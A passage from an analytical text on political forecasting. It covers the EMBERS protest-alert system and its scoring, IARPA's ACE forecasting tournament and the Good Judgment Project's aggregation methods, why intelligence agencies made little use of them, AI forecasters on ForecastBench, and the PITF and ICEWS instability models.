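Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give an example. On 3 March 2013, EMBERS sent an alert about a protest in the Brazilian city of Curitiba, with a stated probability of 100%. The scorers paired it with a protest in Matinhos, 84.5 km away:

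| | Alert | Event on MITRE's list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March | 8 March | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba | Matinhos | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Type | Unrest over wages, non-violent | Unrest over housing, non-violent | 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.66 |
| Group | Education | Education | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.09 out of 4 |

The score for type gave a third of a point for unrest of any kind, a third for the right cause and a third for correctly predicting whether it would be violent. So an alert with the wrong town, day and cause scored more than three out of four. The alert may have been about a different protest that never took place, or that no newspaper covered.

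Lead time was the number of days from the alert to the first newspaper report. The first report of this protest appeared on 9 March, giving the alert a lead time of six days, though it came only five days before the protest. Under this rule, even an alert sent on the day of a protest had a lead time of one day if newspapers covered the protest the next morning.

### Targets and results

IARPA set targets that rose each year:

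| | Month 12: target | Result | Month 24: target | Result | Month 36: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Quality score (of 4) | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Probability score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

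EMBERS beat most of its targets, but it never met its quality target and missed the final recall target by 0.01. MITRE scored forecasts made in advance, so these results are better evidence than exists for most early warning software, but each row still needs some interpretation.

Lead time was the easiest target to meet. The developers credit announced protests, which organisers sometimes advertise weeks ahead. But the planned-protest model's average lead was only 4.08 days in March 2014, when the whole system's average was over seven. The baseline model, which repeated recent protests, issued its alerts two weeks ahead by design and probably accounts for part of the long average lead.

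The probability score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. At month 36, 87% of alerts matched an event. Giving every alert a probability of 87% would have scored 0.89, while EMBERS scored 0.88. Using each month's match rate in the same way would have scored 0.76 at month 12, when EMBERS scored 0.72, and 0.94 at month 24, when EMBERS scored 0.89. Nobody could have known the right constant in advance, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that alerts with higher probabilities did match more often. Still, an analyst would have lost little by ignoring the probabilities and using the overall match rate.

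The precision figures are high partly because the matching rules are loose. In a country with dozens of protests a week, an alert for almost any day will fall within a week of some protest. HRL, one of the losing contractors, reported results on a stricter test for its own system. Of 2,596 forecasts for the second half of 2013, 45.9% had the exact date of a reported protest and a location within 100 km of it, according to Price's summary (2015) of *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* (Compton, Lee and colleagues, 2014). EMBERS was a different system and might have done better on that test, but the gap between HRL's 46% and EMBERS's 87% gives an idea of how much the rules could matter.

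### Against a model that knows only the past

EMBERS outperformed a simple model that used only the frequency of protests in the previous three months. In 2013, it produced almost twice as many alerts with a perfect score of 4. Its average quality score was about 0.4 points higher than the simple model's when the predicted and actual protests only had to be in the same country to match, and 1.0 points higher when they had to be within 300 km of each other. So EMBERS added information, mainly about where protests would happen.

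The advantage varied with events. In June 2013, when huge protests swept Brazil, EMBERS led by nearly half a point. In November 2013, an ordinary month, the two performed about equally. Within EMBERS, the baseline model had an average quality score of 3.0 in one month's comparison, as good as any of the four models that read the news or Twitter, and the combined system reached only 3.11. (These averages cover only alerts that matched an event, so they don't measure how many protests each model found.)

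An advantage over a simple model is most valuable in unusual months, so the developers tested those separately. They identified 13 cases in which a country had far more protests of a particular kind in a month than the previous three months would suggest, and found that EMBERS had much better recall in them than the simple model. But the simple model worked by extending the previous three months, so it was bound to do badly on cases chosen for departing from them. A model that extended last week's count, like the CDC's baseline for flu, would have been harder to beat once protests were under way.

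### Protests that no newspaper reported

Self, who worked on EMBERS, explains in *User Interfaces for an Open Source Indicators Forecasting System* (2015) that IARPA defined an event as any gathering that a news outlet reported afterwards. An alert about a strike that no paper covered therefore counted as false, just as an alert about an outbreak does when no authority confirms it.

This bias can also make EMBERS look better, because the software looked for announcements of protests in newspapers and MITRE used newspapers to find reports of them. If a union's plans for a march make the news, the march itself probably will too, so the protests that were easiest for EMBERS to forecast were also the most likely to be on MITRE's list. Its recall among all protests, reported or not, was probably well below 79%.

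MITRE's list of protests is more reliable than the automated ones because its staff read the articles themselves, but this also made it too expensive to extend to the whole world. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), whose team included the head of the EMBERS project, compared MITRE's list with two automated databases, ICEWS and GDELT. The correlation was only 0.23 with ICEWS and 0.22 with GDELT, though agreement improved during large waves of protest and when the researchers compared weeks or months instead of days. Errors in the databases probably explain most of the disagreement, since only 21% of GDELT's working links led to a real protest.

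### Three misses

In June 2013 a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2014 that EMBERS had successfully forecast the "uptick", but *EMBERS at 4 years* acknowledges that the system missed the start and captured only the growth that followed. Its later successes included an alert issued the day before a clash between police and about 5,000 protesters at a football match in Fortaleza. By then, crowds had been gathering in the tournament's host cities, and the match dates were public.

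EMBERS's miss in Mexico came during protests over 43 students who had disappeared in September 2014 after police opened fire on a demonstration. EMBERS forecast the first increase in protests about three days ahead. It also forecast a nationwide protest for 1 December, but not the cities where people would gather, so it badly underestimated the number of events that day. Protesters had chosen the anniversary of the president's inauguration and organised under the tag #1Dmx, and the software did not recognise "1D" as a date.

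The developers caused the third failure in early 2015, when they replaced the component that interprets dates with one that supported more languages, but not Portuguese. They translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese, but the software could no longer recognize some dates, such as "catorze dias" ("fourteen days"), and the planned-protest model began to miss announcements. That March, around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS detected the beginning of the protests but not their sudden growth. The developers then corrected the rules with the help of language experts and tested them on past data.

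Like the silent news feeds on the Robert Koch Institute's EIOS board, this fault would have looked to a user like a quiet period. A test on old data before the change could have caught this kind of fault.

### Announced and spontaneous protests

Two of the three failures came from misreading dates, which shows how much EMBERS depended on people announcing their plans. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, examined 288 protests and found earlier announcements of 225 (78%). Only 49 were clearly spontaneous. Organisers announce protests because large ones are more effective, and they can't gather a large crowd without publishing a time and place.

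The planned-protest model used fairly simple technology to take advantage of this. It searched for 112 phrases in news and blogs and 156 in tweets, and ignored any tweet that fewer than 20 people had shared. Maintaining it took about a quarter of one engineer's time. In March 2014 it found 51% of the protests on MITRE's list, with a precision of 73%. The share it found ranged from 80% in Chile to 3% in El Salvador, which the developers attribute to lower use of social media in small countries.

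Software may be able to detect the anger behind a spontaneous protest but not recognise what will trigger it. Many governments raise bus fares, usually without causing riots. To forecast Brazil's protests in early June 2013, EMBERS would have had to recognise that this fare increase was different. About 68% of its alerts during that wave came from the planned-protest model, even though the article on planned protests describes most of the later demonstrations as unplanned. Both can be true if the model found the protests that people had publicly called for and missed the others.

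The developers also tested EMBERS without some of its sources. Without news and blogs, its lead time fell by 55%. Without social media, precision rose by 79% and lead time by 30%, but recall fell by a third. News and blogs therefore gave EMBERS most of its lead time, while Twitter and Facebook helped it catch more protests but also caused many false alerts. A later paper, *Study of Manifestation of Civil Unrest on Twitter* (2021), examined riots in Johannesburg and protests over a massacre in Burayu, Ethiopia, and found plenty of Twitter activity during both events but little beforehand.

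### How analysts used the alerts

The developers report that analysts used EMBERS in two ways. Some used it as a first filter, wanting as many alerts as possible and then applying their usual methods to decide which deserved attention. Others used it as a source of data on a single country or question, such as whether disruption in oil markets leads to unrest, and wanted only alerts that were likely to be right. Because no single setting suited both groups, the developers attached an estimated quality score to each alert, which analysts could use to receive more alerts or fewer.

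Analysts also needed a reason to believe an alert. As Self notes, a forecasting system can have high precision and recall and still produce alerts that users find uninteresting or don't trust. The developers built an "audit trail" that let analysts trace any alert back to the original tweets and articles, and software that wrote a short explanation of each alert.

The published example of an EMBERS alert concerns a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. The explanation lists the people involved, the reasons for the protest and similar recent alerts. It also includes a statistical significance to fourteen decimal places and a date ten months in the future. More importantly, it mentions that opposition supporters planned to march to the Interior Ministry on 18 February, and cites an article from the day before. An analyst who followed Venezuela would almost certainly have known about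 the march. The alert would have been more useful to someone responsible for ten countries, who can't read every local paper.

### Did anyone outside the project confirm its use?

Government agencies made only partial use of EMBERS. Goodman's article praises its "phenomenal accuracy" but reports that agencies were "not concertedly acting" on its predictions in March 2015, a month before the programme was due to end. Jason Matheny, who ran OSI at IARPA, told her that more than a dozen agencies received regular updates on the research, but would not name those that wanted to adopt it. The project's head, Naren Ramakrishnan, said the CDC used EMBERS alerts, presumably its disease forecasts.

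So agencies knew about EMBERS, and some analysts probably read its alerts. No public account describes an embassy closure, a travel warning or any other decision prompted by an alert. Secrecy could hide such cases, as with Singapore's RAHS. But OSI was a research programme. Its targets were for accuracy and lead time, and none required anyone to use the forecasts.

The article also lists the 2012 impeachment of Paraguay's president among the events EMBERS predicted. EMBERS began issuing forecasts in November 2012, months after the impeachment, so that prediction must have come from a test on past data.

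### Forecasting dissent

A government that knows where and when people will protest can use that knowledge to protect them or to stop them. The developers acknowledge that both democracies and dictatorships could abuse such software, but argue that it can also help citizens. Protests can harm marchers, bystanders and shopkeepers, and may become unnecessary if officials learn of a grievance early and deal with it. The developers add that dictatorships often collapse violently because they lack reliable information about what people think, so forecasts might encourage some of them to negotiate.

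EMBERS alerts gave the location of an expected protest to the nearest city and the time to the day, along with the group involved and whether to expect violence. A police commander needs this information. But the alerts gave the cause only as one of seven broad classes, such as "housing", which would tell a housing minister almost nothing about why people were protesting.

*Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) examined 53 research papers on forecasting unrest, including several on EMBERS, and found that the protesters' point of view was almost completely absent. The papers usually described protest as a risk to the state or to business, and many listed labour strikes among the events to predict. One paper, unconnected with EMBERS, proposed to help police "completely stop such activity".

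Ramakrishnan responded to such concerns by saying that EMBERS followed crowds, not individuals, apart from public figures. Much of what it collected was also public because organisers want people to know about a march. That limits the harm, since police can already read a Facebook event page. But no police force can read every page in ten countries, so the software exposes union branches that could once count on being overlooked. Karen Greenberg, a national security scholar at Fordham University, argued in Goodman's article that governments should set legal and ethical limits when such projects start, because agencies later say they can't do without the projects.

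### From public posts to intercepted messages

The developers extended EMBERS to the Middle East and North Africa in July 2014. Eight months later Scott Miller of Raytheon BBN, which had joined the team, told Goodman that the predictions for the region were "not there yet".

IARPA's next programme covered the same region using different data. IARPA's *Mercury* describes a programme to forecast military action, terrorism, political crises and disease from foreign signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. IARPA planned to run it from January 2016 to January 2019, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts Mercury Program funding opportunity* (2015). Its manager, Kristen Jordan, called it a "natural follow on" to OSI in The Cipher Brief's *Predictive Analytics*. She said every forecast would have an audit trail and analysts should use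 the forecasts to decide where to look more closely. In July 2018 IARPA also opened a public contest, the Mercury Challenge (IARPA, 2018), whose tasks included forecasting the number of non-violent protests in Jordan and Egypt, Intelligence Community News reported.

Mercury raised a harder ethical question than EMBERS had, because it used phone calls that intelligence agencies had intercepted instead of posts that people wanted strangers to read, such as Facebook announcements of marches. Outsiders also had a harder time checking the forecasts, because they could no longer look up the tweets and articles behind an alert.

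## IARPA's forecasting tournaments and their use by intelligence agencies

EMBERS forecast protests by using software to analyse news and social media. In the same years, another IARPA programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), collected forecasts from thousands of people and used software mainly to combine them. ACE produced some of the best evidence that a government can improve its forecasts of political events, but US intelligence agencies have made almost no use of the method.

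### Five teams and a daily score

Five teams entered the tournament in 2011. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists the lead contractors as George Mason University, the University of California, Berkeley, and three research and engineering organisations. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which came from Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania.

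The intelligence agencies chose about 100 questions a year, each with a deadline and a definite answer. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Others concerned oil prices or clashes between China and Japan at sea. Every day, each team sent its forecasts to an independent evaluator. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the evaluator compared them with the simple average of a benchmark group's forecasts, and IARPA wanted the teams to beat that average by more than 50%.

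The Good Judgment Project scored its forecasters with the older version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). It averaged the scores over every day a question was open, which rewarded accurate early forecasts. If the event happened, a forecaster who said 50% for 90 days and then 95% for the last ten would score 0.45, while one who said 80% throughout would score 0.08.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with university degrees. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150, regardless of accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, in teams or in a prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Some also took a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them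 to start from base rates. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, into five teams and called them "superforecasters".

The table gives average scores in the second year, for questions that were open for at least a month. Lower is better.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
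| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. For an early warning system, that gain in time may matter more than the final score. People chose which questions to answer, so some of the differences could come from picking easy ones, but the superforecasters still led by a wide margin after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their lead would have shrunk in the second, but it did not.

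### From many forecasts to one

The project's software combined individual forecasts in three steps, described in *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012). It gave some people's forecasts more weight, at first based on tests of intelligence and political knowledge and later also on past accuracy. It reduced the weight of older forecasts, which lost most of their influence within days. Finally, it pushed the weighted average away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%.

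Suppose four people forecast whether a prime minister will resign by June. Ana has a good record, so her forecast counts double, and the software halves the weight of a forecast every two days:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Weight for record | Age of forecast | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 2 | Made today | 2 |
| Ben | 70% | 1 | Made today | 1 |
| Chloe | 60% | 1 | 2 days | 0.5 |
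| Dev | 30% | 1 | 6 days | 0.125 |

The simple average is 60%, but the weighted average is 73%, mainly because Dev's old forecast hardly counts. The software then applies this formula, in which p is the weighted average and a sets the strength of the push:

final forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Ungar and colleagues used values between 3 and 4, and a value of 3 turns the 73% forecast into 95%. If the prime minister resigns, this adjustment improves the score from 0.15 to 0.005. If not, it worsens the score from 1.06 to 1.81. The adjustment therefore improves the average score only if events like this one happen more than 84% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

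Pushing the average forecast closer to 0% or 100% helped because an average of many forecasts tends to be too cautious. People who know little about a question stay near 50% and pull the average toward it. Even well-informed people may each hold only part of the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias nobody knows. Two experts each see one toss, both tosses come up heads, and each expert puts the chance of heads next time at two-thirds. The average is also two-thirds, but someone who had seen both tosses would say three-quarters. If the experts had seen the same toss, two-thirds would be right and adjusting the average would be a mistake. This is probably why the superforecaster teams, whose members shared what they knew, needed little or no adjustment, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing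 through Information Diversity* (2015).

Pushing the average forecast toward 0% or 100% is risky for rare disasters. With the exponent *a* set to 3, an average forecast of a 10% chance of war becomes about 0.14%. That usually improves the score, because the war usually doesn't happen, but a minister would want to hear about a 10% chance and would ignore a 0.14% chance. Ungar and colleagues acknowledged that their values of *a* would not suit every problem.

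### The results

The Good Judgment Project beat its target in both of the first two years. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that the project's best method was 60% more accurate than the control group's simple average and 40% more accurate than the other teams. The margins vary by year and source. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 60% over the control group in the first year and 78% in the second, and 30% to 70% over rival teams. IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

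Most of the gain came from the software. Tetlock and colleagues attribute a 35% improvement over a simple average to the statistical methods, and about 10% each to training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters. The lead over the other teams may also be partly because four of the five teams had trouble finding and keeping enough volunteers.

Prediction markets did not beat every type of poll, although in theory they should. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that the project's market was more accurate than a simple average of poll forecasts but less accurate than team polls that software had combined. The team polls' advantage was greatest early in questions that stayed open for a long time. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) later found that markets and polls were about equally accurate in the last season, and that a small group of elite forecasters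 beat a crowd three times as large, whether they used a market or a poll. For an agency that wants good forecasts, keeping records that identify its best forecasters therefore matters more than choosing between a market and a poll.

### Did volunteers beat analysts with secret information?

The control group were volunteers, so beating them did not show that the project could beat professional analysts. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who had access to intercepts and other secrets. The claim made the project famous, but it rests on weaker evidence than it appears to.

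The comparison used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ODNI and IARPA had opened on a classified network in 2010. Analysts traded with points instead of money. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared its forecasts with the project's on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method scored an average of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the analysts' market's 0.23.

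That method combined superforecasters with ordinary volunteers rather than using superforecasters alone, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and they admit that the company's website had added to the confusion. They add that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so he must have relied at least partly on something else.

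The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The research consultancy Arb (2022) notes in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that Goldstein's team picked the project's best method after seeing the results, though this matters little because several other methods came within 2% of it. More importantly, the project's own prediction market, which used the same mechanism as the analysts' market, was only about as accurate as theirs, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. Most of the 34.7% difference may therefore come from the software that combined the volunteers' forecasts, and the analysts might have done as well if it had combined theirs.

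It is still remarkable that volunteers in an ordinary market matched analysts who could read secret reports, but this does not show that secrets are useless or that amateurs know more than specialists. Analysts could trade on any question, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble. IARPA (2017) published millions of the project's forecasts, but much of the information about the analysts' market is classified, so nobody outside government can check how often analysts traded outside their specialties.

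Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the analysts' market with the agencies' written reports. Because reports rarely contain numbers, they asked experienced analysts to read 41 reports and estimate the probabilities implied by 99 forecasts in them. The market was more accurate. However, Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the result depended on only five readers, and that those whose own forecasts were poor also extracted poor forecasts from the reports (a correlation of 0.98). The study may therefore have measured the readers' skill as much as the reports' accuracy. But if five professionals can read such different probabilities into the same text, a policymaker can too, which is a reason to put numbers in the reports.

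### SciCast and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA continued to fund forecasting research, including SciCast, a public prediction market on science and technology. George Mason University, one of the losing teams in ACE, ran it until 2015. Participants could link questions, so that a trade on the price of lithium could also change the forecast for sales of electric cars. Linking questions is useful for forecasting technology because one advance often depends on another. But many important questions about technology take a decade to settle, and a project that lasts a few years can only score forecasts on questions that settle before it ends.

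The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2018, combined people with statistical models. The team led by the University of Southern California showed some participants the models' forecasts and gave others only charts of past data. Over eight months and 398 questions, the combined system was more accurate than people working without the models. The models needed past numerical data, such as oil prices, so they could help much less with predicting whether a particular leader would lose power.

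### Why the agencies did not adopt the method

The analysts' prediction market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The agencies also circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course among their analysts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the main study of the subject, draws on interviews with 25 people from the intelligence agencies, the military, the State Department and other parts of government. None of the officials interviewed knew of any attempt to use the project's polling method in a finished report.

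The researchers sorted the explanations into five types, and an interviewee could give more than one:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who cited it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including the lack of an office in charge | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

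No office took long-term responsibility for the market. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took the market on at first and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent system was outside their job of developing new methods.

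Some analysts also had reasons to avoid the market, which gave a junior analyst's forecast as much weight as a senior one's and kept a record of errors. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about such a record. The case study of ACE reports the same reluctance and says that anonymity made people more willing to take part. Others knew little about the market, and one analyst had assumed its users were bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

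Many interviewees thought a senior champion could have solved most of these problems. If an under-secretary had asked to see the market's forecast in every report, analysts would have supplied it. One interviewee said that a few stories of accurate forecasts changing decisions would do more to win over analysts than any study of accuracy. The market's supporters apparently lacked such stories, as did supporters of RAHS in Singapore.

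The study probably understates the explanation that the forecasts were not very useful. The researchers found most interviewees through earlier work on forecasting, and all three had published with the leaders of the Good Judgment Project. People who believe in a tool tend to blame the institution when the tool fails. The main question was also about how to make such projects permanent, which encourages answers about offices and budgets.

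### The case against scoring

The agencies had better reasons than fear of embarrassment. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes decisions do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another said that the tools' supporters preferred questions "that can be measured" to those that mattered for policy. A tournament needs a question with a deadline and an undisputed answer, such as whether a president will leave office by June. An official is more likely to ask what the president wants, or how the president would respond to sanctions. A probability alone doesn't help with those questions, and neither the market nor ACE systematically collected forecasters' reasoning.

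The difference between a 20% and a 40% forecast can affect a decision. If an embassy should evacuate once the chance of an attack passes 30%, it should evacuate at 40% but not at 20%. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which such differences influenced national security professionals' choices. But most forecasts are not tied to a decision with a known threshold, and the tournament's organisers did not require anyone to name a threshold. They could have started from decisions that officials were about to make and asked the officials what probability would change their minds.

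*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, reported that many intelligence officials also resisted scientific measurement of accuracy and preferred to have reviewers critique an analysis. A review can catch bad reasoning that happened to produce a correct forecast, which a single score can't. But reviewers who know how events turned out will find it hard to judge the reasoning fairly, and without scores nobody can tell whether an agency's "likely" means 55% or 90%. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that agencies could measure accuracy without changing how analysts work, and that this would protect them from critics who judge them by a few famous failures, such as the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons.

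Sixty per cent of the interviewees in Samotin's study wanted to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. A requirement might still have been useful, because it would have left a record of when the analysts and the crowd disagreed and which was right.

### Cosmic Bazaar, RAND and AI forecasters

Britain built its platform inside government. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a website where civil servants, intelligence staff, diplomats and academics anonymously forecast geopolitical events and debate their reasons. Anonymity and debate address two of the American complaints, but they don't ensure that ministers read the forecasts.

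The RAND Forecasting Initiative is an American forecasting platform open to the public. It began in 2020 as Foretell, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and later moved to RAND, a policy research institute. It focuses on technology and security questions that matter to policymakers, which should help with the complaint about irrelevant questions.

AI systems could replace the crowd, and they have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of top forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuously updated test called ForecastBench, reported that AI models were forecasting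 as well as superforecasters.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what part of that test measures. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price, so they could match the market by copying it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. An AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest. The two may well be equally good, but neither has shown on these questions that it adds anything to the price.

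An intelligence agency would want forecasts on questions that no market covers, so it should test AI systems on those. The test would take little work, because an AI system can answer thousands of questions a day, while ACE's volunteers needed about an hour a week to keep up with theirs. An AI system can also answer a question that an official thought of that morning and write out its reasons, which would meet two of the objections in Samotin's study. The agency would still need an office to run the system and keep its scores.

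## Models that warn of political violence, from PITF to Raven Sentry

The volunteers in IARPA's tournament answered questions that officials had written. US agencies have also paid for statistical models that rate every country for its risk of political violence and update the ratings as new data arrive. The CIA has funded one such project since the 1990s, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began another in 2007. US forces in Afghanistan later used similar methods to warn of attacks on individual towns. Published accuracy figures for these systems range from about 70% to over 90%, but they measure different things.

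### Four variables and a two-year lead

In 1994, at Vice President Al Gore's request, the US government set up a group of academics to forecast when states would fail. They worked as consultants to the CIA, first as the State Failure Task Force and later as the Political Instability Task Force (PITF). *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the group's best-known model.

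"Instability" covers civil wars, genocides, and sudden collapses of democracy or central authority. The researchers counted 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003. An episode began in only 1.9% of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), so they used a method from medical research on rare diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, and compared conditions two years before the onset. For example, if an African country fell into instability in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three stable African countries.

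They tested dozens of variables and kept four:

| Risk factor | Compared with | Odds of instability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Fewer than four | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | The 25th percentile | 7 times higher |
| State discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 2 times higher |

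A partial democracy with factionalism holds competitive elections, but its parties treat politics as a winner-takes-all fight between rival groups. The researchers cite Thailand before the 2006 coup as one example. Infant mortality is a rough measure of poverty and weak government.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coders who rate countries for factionalism consider low-level violence, such as attacks on voters. If so, the model would partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest to the model. The effect of factionalism hardly changed, which is good evidence that the rating reflects more than existing unrest.

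More complicated methods, including neural networks, did not produce substantially better forecasts. The model was still 75% accurate with data from four years before an onset, which suggests that it identifies fragile countries fairly well but is little help in predicting when they will break down.

### How many flagged countries stayed stable

In the matched sample, the model correctly classified about 80% of onsets and 82% of stable cases. But a quarter of the countries in that sample were about to become unstable, a far higher share than in the world as a whole.

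The researchers therefore ran a more realistic test. They ranked every eligible country by risk each year from 1995 to 2004, using a model fitted only to earlier data, and counted a place in the riskiest fifth as a warning. They left out countries already in the middle of an episode, so every correct warning was for a new one.

| | Became unstable | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 251 |
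| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |

The base rate was 21 in 1,246, or 1.7%. Recall was 86%, and the false-alarm rate was 233 in 1,225, or 19%. The base-rate formula then gives:

precision = (0.857 × 0.0169) ÷ (0.857 × 0.0169 + 0.190 × 0.983) ≈ 7%

About 93% of the warnings were therefore false alarms. In a typical year, the analyst would have had a list of 25 countries, about two of which became unstable when predicted.

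The model's overall accuracy was 81%, but an analyst who called every country stable every year would have scored 98%. The model was still useful because a flagged country had a 7% chance of becoming unstable, compared with 0.3% for the others. That large difference could help an official decide which embassies need more staff. It is a weak basis for anything expensive, since only about one in 14 of the flagged countries was about to break down.

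The matched sample can easily mislead readers about how often an onset follows a high risk score. In that sample, 87% of the country-years in the riskiest tenth preceded an onset. In the test on all countries, the riskiest tenth contained 14 onsets among roughly 125 country-years, or about 11%. In *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001), the first independent evaluation of the task force, King and Zeng had already criticised its earlier work for producing probabilities that were too high and exaggerating its accuracy. Goldstone and colleagues adopted the correction King and Zeng recommended.

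Some of the false alarms may just have come early. The researchers estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years. That estimate also comes from the matched samples, so it is probably too high.

The test also had a flaw that favoured the model. The imaginary analyst used only earlier data to set the weights, but the researchers had chosen the four variables with data up to 2003. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which occurred in autocracies that the model had rated fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If they are right, PITF's model has the same weakness as Google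 Flu Trends, which relied on a relationship found in old data continuing to hold.

### Who used PITF's forecasts

Philip Schrodt, a political scientist who worked on several of these projects, said in a 2013 presentation to the State Department, *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, that the government had actively used PITF's models since about 2005. He did not name a decision they had influenced. Some uses may be secret, since a working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributed PITF's low public profile largely to its intelligence connections.

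Schrodt (2017) was less encouraging four years later. In a lecture, *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, he said that forecasters had enjoyed "the luxury of no one paying attention to any of our predictions". He also said that if a government heeds a warning and prevents a crisis, the warning is scored as a false alarm, so a model that officials used well could seem to get worse. He did not expect this problem to arise soon.

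### ICEWS and the coding of news into events

PITF's variables change slowly, so its list of risky countries probably changes little from year to year. DARPA wanted forecasts that responded to the news, so it launched the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. It had spent $40 million on the system by 2011, which made ICEWS the largest quantitative study of conflict since the 1970s.

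The software extracted "events" from news stories, recording who did what to whom and when. For the sentence "Police arrested forty opposition members on Tuesday", it would record the police as the source, the arrest as the action and the opposition as the target. It identified these by matching words against long dictionaries of political actors and verb phrases. In the first phase it read only the first four sentences of each of 8 million stories and extracted about 3 million events. Models then searched the event counts for patterns that had preceded earlier crises.

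Analysts could receive forecasts of five types of crisis: rebellion (a fight for autonomy or independence), insurgency (an attempt to overthrow the government), ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crisis and international crisis. The first version covered only Asia.

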